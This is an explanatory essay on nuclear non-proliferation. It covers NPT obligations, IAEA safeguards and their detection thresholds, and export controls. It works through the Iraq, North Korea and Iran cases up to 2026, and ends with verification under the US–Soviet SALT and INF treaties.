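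Under the treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers, which all exploded a nuclear device before 1967, may keep their weapons but must not give them to anyone or help others build them. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also promise to accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, monitoring and inspections to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons.

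In return, the non-nuclear countries keep an "inalienable right" to civil nuclear power, and countries able to help them with it should do so. All members, including the five nuclear states, must also "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for this, and the American and Soviet arsenals kept growing for years after it took effect.

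Any member may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain these events to the other members and the Security Council, but it needs nobody's approval. The clause matters because the treaty allows national enrichment and reprocessing plants, which the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed to forbid. A country can build these plants legally, accumulate material under inspection, and then give notice.

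The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It now has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have built nuclear weapons. By the 2026 review conference, only North Korea had announced that it was leaving.

The inspection rules are also unequal for the two classes. A non-nuclear member must place all its nuclear material under safeguards, while the five nuclear powers choose which civilian facilities to offer. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the IAEA's finding that the five powers' nuclear material in "selected facilities" had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as their agreements allow.

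### How inspectors check a country's books

Under safeguards, a government first declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where it keeps that material and how each plant works. It must describe a new plant before any material enters. Inspectors visit to check whether each plant matches its description.

The agency then audits the plant's material accounts. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships out 60. It should end the year with 90. If the year-end measurement is 89, the plant has one kilogram of "material unaccounted for", and the agency must judge whether the gap is a theft, a clerical slip or a measurement error. This method works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but less well for liquids and powders. A large reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and if its measurements were accurate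 only to 1 percent, accounting alone could not distinguish a loss of 80 kilograms from measurement error.

Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If a seal on a container is intact, inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. A camera over a storage pond records anyone who moves the fuel. During visits, inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's reports, count and measure items, and take samples for analysis. They have to allow for deception, because a government might falsify its records, put dummy fuel in place of the real thing, or borrow material from another plant while the inspectors are there.

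IAEA inspectors rarely measure every item, so they check a random sample. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, and the government has secretly emptied four. Inspectors who open 11 containers have about a 20 percent chance of finding at least one empty one. For a 90 percent chance, they must open 87. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary uses these two percentages as its "low" and "high" levels of detection. The agency picked these figures and planned its work around them, whereas negotiators of the test ban never agreed on how much detection was enough.

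### Eight kilograms and one month

The official aim of safeguards is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. Neither phrase had a numerical definition until 1977, when an advisory group of technical experts supplied numbers as provisional guidelines for planning inspections (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

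The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched below 20 percent. These figures allow for material lost during manufacture.

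The time limits are based on how long a country would need to turn stolen material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency assumes the worst case, in which the country already has the necessary workshops, has practised on substitute materials, and has built and tested every other part of the weapon.

| Material diverted | Work still to do | Time to make metal parts | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
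| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | Cast and machine it | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or fresh mixed fuel | Convert to metal first | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | Separate them from intensely radioactive waste first | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | Enrich the uranium, or breed new material from thorium in a reactor | 3–12 months | One year |

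The goals determine how often inspectors must come, and each is close to the longest conversion time in its row, except for metal. If a government removed plutonium oxide the day after an inspection and the next inspection was 30 days later, it could have the metal parts ready 9 to 23 days before the inspectors returned. Cochran found the one-month goal puzzling because it is longer than the conversion time but too short for diplomacy. In his view, the agency's staff could not write their report to its governing board before the country had finished the conversion.

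This criticism is sound for a country that already holds separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium and has a complete weapons workshop ready. Few non-nuclear countries are in that position. For a country with only low-enriched uranium, breakout time is much longer and inspectors have a real chance to raise the alarm. Safeguards therefore work best where countries hold little weapon-usable material, but the treaty does not limit how much they may hold.

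The quantities are also open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium is not the minimum for a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms. Moore estimates that if the IAEA halved its figure, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, and its member governments already underfund it. The threshold therefore partly reflects how much inspection those governments will fund.

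The agency has since moved away from identical rules for every country. It now studies how each country could obtain a significant quantity and sets its detection targets accordingly. The quantities and conversion times in the 2022 glossary are the same as in 2001.

### Looking for what a government leaves out

Under the basic safeguards agreement, inspectors mostly visited places that the government had listed, so they could miss undeclared activity elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement whose model text its board approved in 1997.

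A government that accepts the protocol must report on much more than nuclear material. Its declaration covers uranium mines, research on enrichment and reprocessing, factories that make parts for centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium), and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to see these places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on site. They can also wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which are hard to clean away and show how far a plant has enriched its uranium.

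When a country has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, the IAEA can conclude that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Without the protocol, the agency normally draws that conclusion only about the material the country has declared. The protocol is voluntary, and about 50 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have not brought it into force.

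Commercial secrecy was an obstacle here as well. In the early 1980s, six countries with an interest in centrifuge technology worked out how inspectors could enter centrifuge halls. The visits had to be hard to predict, so that a cheat could not stop enriching for weapons before the inspectors arrived, but the operators did not want outsiders to study their designs. The Additional Protocol allows a similar compromise, in which the owner may cover sensitive equipment as long as the inspectors can still verify what they came to check. This eases the conflict between openness and security because the inspectors need to check only something narrow. For example, particles wiped from a surface reveal the level of enrichment without showing how the centrifuge works.

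### Controls on the sellers

Export controls supplement inspections of the buyers of nuclear technology by restricting the sellers. The NPT forbids its members to supply nuclear material, or equipment designed to process it, to a non-nuclear country unless the material will be under safeguards. The treaty does not list the equipment, so in 1974 a group of exporting members drew up a "trigger list" of items whose sale would trigger the safeguards requirement.

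That May, India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Neither India nor France, one of the main exporters, had signed the treaty. The leading suppliers, including France, began to meet in London and agreed on common guidelines outside the treaty. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which grew to 48 governments.

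When a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group receives an order for items such as reactor components, it checks the order against the group's control list. It asks the buyer's government to promise to use the items peacefully, guard them and not resell them without permission. Since 1992, members have also required safeguards on all nuclear material and facilities in the buyer's country, and a second list has covered dual-use goods such as precision machine tools. The guidelines are legally binding only in members that have written them into their own law. The group has also made exceptions to its rules, including exempting India from the full safeguards requirement in 2008.

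Smugglers got around the controls. A.Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment programme, ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to several countries. But buying through such a network takes time and money, and each purchase gives intelligence services a chance to detect it.

### Why only nine countries have the bomb

Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk for the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that almost every other invention of the 1940s has spread around the world. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. After India's test, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built them, and South Africa later dismantled its six weapons.

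Scarce material alone cannot explain why more countries have not built a bomb. Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that keep some ability to build one as a hedge, and some poor countries wanted one badly enough to build it. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, a former prime minister of Pakistan, said his people would "eat grass or leaves" to get it. Scarcity made the bomb slow and expensive to build, which gave other influences time to take effect.

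A 1963 American forecast offers a rough test of whether security guarantees discouraged countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Defence Secretary McNamara named eight countries that might acquire them within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Four eventually did. The three with a formal American security guarantee (Australia, Japan and West Germany) abstained. Of the five without one, only Sweden abstained.

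That pattern favours alliances as an explanation, but eight countries is a small sample, and other countries fit it badly. Britain and France built bombs while allied with the United States, and North Korea did so despite its treaty with China. It is also hard to tell whether allies held back because they felt protected or because they were pressured. The United States protected allies on the understanding that they would stay non-nuclear, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in eastern Europe.

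Sanctions and military force are hard to judge because they are most visible where they have failed to deter. Robichaud finds their record mixed against determined governments but thinks the prospect of them discouraged others. He gives more weight to a norm against acquiring the bomb. Regional treaties helped establish this norm, beginning with one that all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined. By joining, a country could show its neighbours that they had no need to arm against it. In an assurance problem, each side will hold back if it expects the others to, but lacks this kind of signal.

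Yet many countries would have forgone nuclear weapons without any of this. For most of the treaty's members, a nuclear weapon has little military or political use, so they gave up little by signing. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Such figures rest on the assumption that countries able to build the bomb would want to, as did the gloomy forecasts of the early 1960s. The treaty probably had the most effect on the smaller group of countries that had both the means and some interest. Inspections made it harder for them to build a weapon in secret, export controls delayed them by years, and an ally's protection reduced their need for one.

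This success transfers poorly to technologies that everyone wants, because it depended on countries' lack of interest in nuclear weapons. Countries that had already built them showed much less restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union still had some 57,000 between them when the Cold War ended.

### The failed conference of 2026

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review how it is working, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without one, for the third time running. In 2015 the United States rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant that it occupies.

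This time the immediate dispute was over a sentence in the draft saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that he had no consensus and never put the text forward.

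Even if states had agreed on Iran, the review conference would have adopted only a weak document. Earlier drafts had referred to the urgency of disarmament, criticised the expansion of arsenals and mentioned a halt to the production of bomb material. The fourth version contained none of this, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the five nuclear powers, which forced the removal of a call for them to begin disarmament negotiations. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, also thinks the dispute over Iran distracts from the draft's shortcomings.

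The failure changed no member's legal obligations, and inspections do not depend on a final document. But the non-nuclear members accepted inspection as part of an exchange that included a pledge of disarmament. *A Broken Bargain*, from the British think tank BASIC, warns that governments increasingly treat the two commitments as separate. Members that come to see the disarmament pledge as empty still have the right to leave on three months' notice. The next review conference is due in 2031.

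## What happened to states suspected of breaking nuclear rules

IAEA inspectors can report that a government has broken its safeguards agreement, but they cannot punish it. Their findings go to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a country has not complied, the agency's statute requires the Board to tell the UN Security Council. The Board can also report a country if inspectors cannot confirm that no nuclear material has gone missing, even without evidence that the country is building a bomb.

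The Security Council can demand compliance, impose sanctions or authorise force. Each requires nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. In 1946 Baruch failed to remove the veto for nuclear violations, so each of the five can still block action against a friendly state. Without the Council's approval, a country may lawfully use force only in self-defence.

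Three countries have tested this system hardest.

| | Iraq | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation began | Early 1980s | 1992, with a false declaration | 1991, with an unreported uranium import |
| Detected | 1991 | 1992 | 2002–03 |
| Main responses | Disarmament under inspection from 1991, invasion in 2003 | Freeze in return for aid in 1994, UN sanctions from 2006 | UN sanctions from 2006, agreement in 2015, air strikes in 2025 and 2026 |
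| Outcome | Nuclear programme ended in 1991 | First nuclear test in 2006 | No known weapon, but enriched uranium unaccounted for |

Inspectors caught North Korea soonest, yet it is the only one of the three that built a bomb.

### The reactor that Israel bombed

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor that became known as Osiraq. Iraq had wanted a different type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, but France did not supply it. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, nevertheless called the purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in under two minutes.

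Israel claimed self-defence. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid but imposed no penalty, and the raid's legality is still disputed. Defenders call the attack pre-emptive and therefore lawful, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, while critics say that a research reactor under safeguards was not an acute danger.

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the raid on the Osiraq reactor had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it caused much delay. Estimates of the plutonium the reactor could have made ranged from one kilogram a year (the CIA) to eight (Israel), so Iraq would have needed between one and eight years to accumulate the 8 kilograms that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. To make enough for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move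 highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in front of French technicians who worked at the site every day. It would also have needed extra fuel from France, which could have stopped supplying it.

After the raid, Saddam turned to enriching uranium in secret. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses Iraqi sources to argue that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route, but within a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

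Saddam's ambition predated the raid, however. FPRI's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) points to Iraqi state records captured after 2003, including the transcript of a March 1979 meeting, two years before the attack. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) concludes that he wanted nuclear weapons mainly to fight a conventional war against Israel while each side's bombs deterred the other's. He would probably have pursued them without the raid. The raid moved the work from a reactor full of foreigners to workshops that no outsider visited. Israel's destruction of an undeclared Syrian reactor in 2007 better supports the case for preventive strikes, since there is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt it.

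Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre about twice a year. They checked the declared material but did not see the enrichment work in other buildings on the same site. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel. It hoped to finish one bomb before the inspectors noticed, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

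### Iraq disarms and the United States invades

In April 1991 the Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors could go anywhere and destroy what they found, and economic sanctions would stay until they had finished. Iraq cheated at first. That June, soldiers fired warning shots to stop inspectors who were chasing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. Iraq also destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in secret, without inspectors present, and could not prove it afterwards.

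The nuclear part of Iraq's disarmament went well. By early 1994 the IAEA had removed all the weapons-usable material it knew of, and by 1998 it saw no sign that Iraq could still produce any. Then the inspectors left, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for obstructing inspections. Nobody replaced them for four years.

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Officials cited aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, supposedly for centrifuges, and reports that it had sought uranium in Niger. Inspectors returned that November. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, that the documents behind the Niger story were not authentic, and that he had found no evidence of a revived programme. Vice President Dick Cheney replied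 that the agency had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam Hussein was doing.

The invasion began less than two weeks later. The United States and Britain had given up seeking a new resolution to authorise it and relied on older ones. An American team then searched the country for more than a year and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

Cheney had a point about the inspectors' failure in the 1980s, which makes the case uncomfortable for anyone who relies on verification. In 2003 the inspectors had much more access and were right, but their earlier failure and Iraq's long record of obstruction had left them with little credibility. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspections to protect himself from a US government that wanted to overthrow him, a motive that Washington could not easily see.

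### North Korea, caught within months

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. IAEA laboratories tested samples from the reprocessing plant. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium shows when the plutonium was separated. The results indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions, not one, which meant that it was hiding an unknown amount.

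In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it suspected that North Korea had buried nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board reported the case to the Security Council, where China opposed sanctions, and the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

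A year later North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that prevented inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had already made. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. The Pentagon planned an air strike, but Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and a war could have killed huge numbers of people. A visit by former president Jimmy Carter made it possible to negotiate a deal instead.

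Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze the reactor, the reprocessing plant and two larger reactors it was building, and IAEA inspectors stayed to watch them. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors and, until they were ready, 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The freeze held for eight years and the two larger reactors never operated, which was a real gain. But the agreement put off the question of the missing plutonium until construction of the new reactors was well advanced. It also left the fuel rods in North Korea, so the country could resume where it had stopped.

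Both sides failed to meet their commitments. The new reactors ran years behind schedule, and North Korea secretly bought enrichment technology from A.Q. Khan's network. When American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002, the arrangement collapsed within three months. The oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003, it announced that it was leaving the treaty with one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993.

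The Board reported the case again that February, but the Council took no action. The United States was about to invade Iraq, and China, North Korea's main trading partner, still opposed sanctions. North Korea separated the plutonium from its fuel rods, then exploded its first bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme, more than 13 years after the Board first reported the case.

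The inspectors' warning about North Korea was early and accurate, and faster laboratory analysis would not have made it easier to respond. Force endangered Seoul, sanctions depended on China, and the freeze lasted only while both sides wanted it.

### Iran's breakout time

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA then established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for nearly two decades. The agency's board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, and in December 2006 the Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions. Iran kept adding centrifuges anyway, going from a few hundred to about 19,000 by 2013, with roughly half of them running.

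In July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Iran could continue enriching uranium, but under limits meant to keep it far from a bomb. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. It could run 5,060 centrifuges, all of the oldest type. Inspectors gained access to centrifuge workshops and uranium mines as well as the enrichment plants.

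American officials estimated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes a State Department official who called breakout time "a useful metric" for setting goals in the negotiations.

A rough calculation shows how the limits worked together. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and a centrifuge of Iran's oldest type produces about 0.9 of these a year. The IAEA's significant quantity corresponds to about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment. Making that much from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, but making it from uranium already enriched to 3.67 percent takes only about 1,500, because most of the work goes into the first few percent of enrichment.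 Iran's permitted stockpile contained 203 kilograms of uranium, enough for about a quarter of a bomb, so Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium.

| | Starting material | Work needed (units) | Centrifuges | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | Ample low-enriched uranium | 1,500 | 10,000 | 2 months |
| Under the agreement | 203 kg at 3.67%, then natural uranium | 4,400 | 5,060 | Almost 1 year |
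| 2025 stockpile, with only the permitted centrifuges | Uranium at 60% | 60 | 5,060 | 5 days |

These times leave out the weeks needed to rearrange the centrifuges, and they vary with how much of the uranium-235 a plant extracts. They still show that neither limit would have been enough alone. Cutting the centrifuges without capping the stockpile would have given about four months, and capping the stockpile alone about six.

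The one-year estimate covered only the plants that Iran had declared. American intelligence agencies thought a secret plant was a more likely route to a bomb, which is why inspectors' access to workshops and mines mattered. The limits were also temporary and were due to start expiring in January 2026.

### Turning the veto around

Because Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, the negotiators wrote an unusual procedure, known as snapback, into the Security Council resolution that endorsed the agreement. Any party to the agreement could complain that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so ensure that the sanctions returned, even if Russia and China objected.

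The snapback provision covered violations by Iran but not a withdrawal by the United States. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored American sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had found Iran's enrichment within the limits. Iran kept to the limits for another year, began exceeding them in July 2019, and ended the agreement's extra monitoring in February 2021. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, most Security Council members held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving.

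By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, and in May the US Defense Intelligence Agency put its breakout time at "probably less than one week". Going back to the 2015 limits would no longer have restored a full year of breakout time. The Congressional Research Service explains that Iran had learned to run better centrifuges, and no agreement could reverse that.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the procedure expired. The British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper (2025), told Parliament that they had first offered Iran an extension. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, so it failed without a veto, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China refused to recognise them. The procedure got round the veto that both countries hold as permanent members, but it could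 not make them enforce the sanctions. RUSI's *Snapback* treats the dispute as part of a wider crisis of legitimacy in international institutions.

### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States used force against Iran before the sanctions returned. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, both without Security Council authorisation. The bombing lasted until 24 June.

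The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running. The length of the resulting delay is much less certain. The American and Israeli governments put it at up to two years, which Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) found hard to verify because no inspector had been back. American government documents are also inconsistent. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) notes that one national strategy described the programme as "significantly degraded" and the next as "obliterated".

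On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran, partly to stop it from getting a nuclear weapon. The strikes mostly hit missiles, military bases and the leadership. Satellite images showed damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant, but the effect on the nuclear programme is unclear. American intelligence estimated that Iran was nine to twelve months from a weapon, the same as after the 2025 strikes, according to Reuters reporting cited in JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026).

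An interim deal in June 2026 briefly offered a way to end the conflict. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes a draft in which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them. Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported that the head of the IAEA said the deal gave his inspectors access, but that Tehran indicated key sites would stay closed until a final agreement. Fighting later resumed. Six months after the February attack, the two governments were not holding talks on ending the war, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026).

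### What inspectors could see in late 2026

When the bombing of Iran began in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that the country had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, enough for about nine bombs after further enrichment. The agency has not been able to check that material since. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency can give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile. In early 2026 the agency had to rely on commercial satellite images, which showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium.

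Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when Iran was bombed. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. In the quarter before that month's Board meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

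Iran blames the halt in inspections on the attacks and the threat of more. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), in The Jerusalem Post, Iran told other governments that the United States sits on the IAEA's Board and would learn whatever inspectors found, and that nothing guaranteed that this information "would not be used for further attacks". The argument is self-serving, since Iran was already withholding answers before it was bombed, but it also reflects the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The strikes destroyed known plants, but the attackers lost track of the uranium. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, judges that the strikes seriously damaged verification as well as the programme.

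### Giving up a programme, or keeping one

Saddam Hussein gave up his nuclear programme and was still overthrown. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya gave up a smaller programme in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew him in 2011. North Korean state media have cited both men as proof that a government should keep its nuclear weapons. North Korea has faced years of sanctions and isolation over its own weapons, but nobody has invaded it.

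Iran tried to remain able to build a bomb quickly without building one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of Iranian strategy from 2023 to 2025, finds that this helped at first, because American officials worried that pressure would push Iran to expand its programme. In 2024 Iranian officials openly threatened to build weapons if Israel attacked. Israel attacked that April and again in October, and Iran did not carry out the threat. The study concludes that Iran's programme was advanced enough to alarm its enemies and vulnerable enough to tempt them to attack, and that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew.

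North Korea was just as exposed in 1994 but was not attacked, because its artillery already threatened Seoul. Iran had relied on allied militias and missiles to deter attack, and Israel had badly weakened both by the end of 2024. Three cases cannot show that having a bomb makes a state safe, but a government looking at them could reasonably doubt that it would be safer after giving one up.

Enforcement weakens when states doubt that complying will spare them, because a penalty deters cheating only if those who comply escape it. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 after Iraq had disarmed, and in 2018 it restored sanctions on Iran while Iran was keeping its enrichment within the agreed limits. Whatever the reasons for each decision, both reduced what other governments could expect to gain by complying.

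The threshold study still attributes Iran's hesitation to its leaders' doubt that they could finish a weapon before Israel or the United States found out and intervened. Creating that doubt took excellent intelligence and governments willing to act on it. The next country to seek a bomb may be an American ally, which Washington would have more ways to pressure but also more to lose by pressuring.

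## American and Soviet limits on missiles

The Non-Proliferation Treaty set no ceiling on the American and Soviet arsenals. The two countries set their own limits in a series of agreements that began in 1972 and ended in February 2026. In 1972 neither country would allow the other's inspectors onto its territory, but by the summer of 1988 each had a team of them monitoring the gate of one of its missile plants.

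### Counting silos from orbit

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement, often called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against such missiles to two small sites in each country, which the parties later cut to one.

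Each side checked on the other with its own satellites and other sensors, which diplomats called "national technical means". According to a State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into ways to verify an agreement without entering the other side's territory. In 1972 both governments promised not to interfere with these means of verification or deliberately hide weapons from them. This meant that the Soviet Union, which had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, agreed to leave American spy satellites alone.

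The freeze covered launchers because satellites could count silos, which take many months to build. But satellites cannot see how many warheads a missile carries, and the Interim Agreement did not limit warheads. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, the United States was already fitting its missiles with several warheads each, and this lead helped it accept fewer launchers. Both countries then added thousands of warheads without breaking the freeze.

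The US Senate disliked the unequal limits in SALT I and asked for equal ones in future treaties. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. Because nobody could see how many warheads a missile carried, negotiators agreed to count them based on tests. If a country had tested a type of missile with ten warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying ten. The Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments largely kept to it until 1986.

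### Inspectors at the factory gate

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. It travelled on a truck, so satellites could not count it as reliably as a missile in a silo. NATO responded in 1983 by deploying American missiles in Europe. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban was easier to check than a ceiling, because a single missile seen anywhere after the deadline would be a violation.

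The United States had been proposing on-site inspections for more than 30 years. By July 1987 the Soviet Union had accepted them in principle, along with exchanges of data, according to a treaty history posted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The United States then dropped its demand for the right to inspect any suspicious site, because American intelligence agencies and weapons manufacturers did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right. The final treaty limited inspections to listed sites. This is an example of the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

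Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), explains how the inspections worked. The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles, with locations and measurements. From July 1988, teams of ten inspectors had 60 days to check these lists at 130 Soviet and 31 American sites. Other teams watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that the bases had closed.

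Each country could also carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and both used all 60. The host had nine hours to get the inspectors to the site they named, and they could stay for up to 24 hours. Each country could also post up to 30 resident inspectors in the other to watch the gates of one plant around the clock for up to 13 years. The Americans were at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, the arrangement at Votkinsk led to marriages.

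By the end of May 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones. The Soviet Union destroyed more because it had more, but both countries ended with none of the missiles covered by the treaty. The American inspection agency counted 452 inspections by its own teams and 270 visits by foreign teams, according to a summary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

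Most inspectors carried simple equipment, such as tape measures, scales, torches and Polaroid cameras, but they needed more to tell two Soviet missiles apart. The Soviet Union was converting some SS-20 bases to house the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters, and American negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister might conceal a banned SS-20. The Soviet Union did not want to open every canister.

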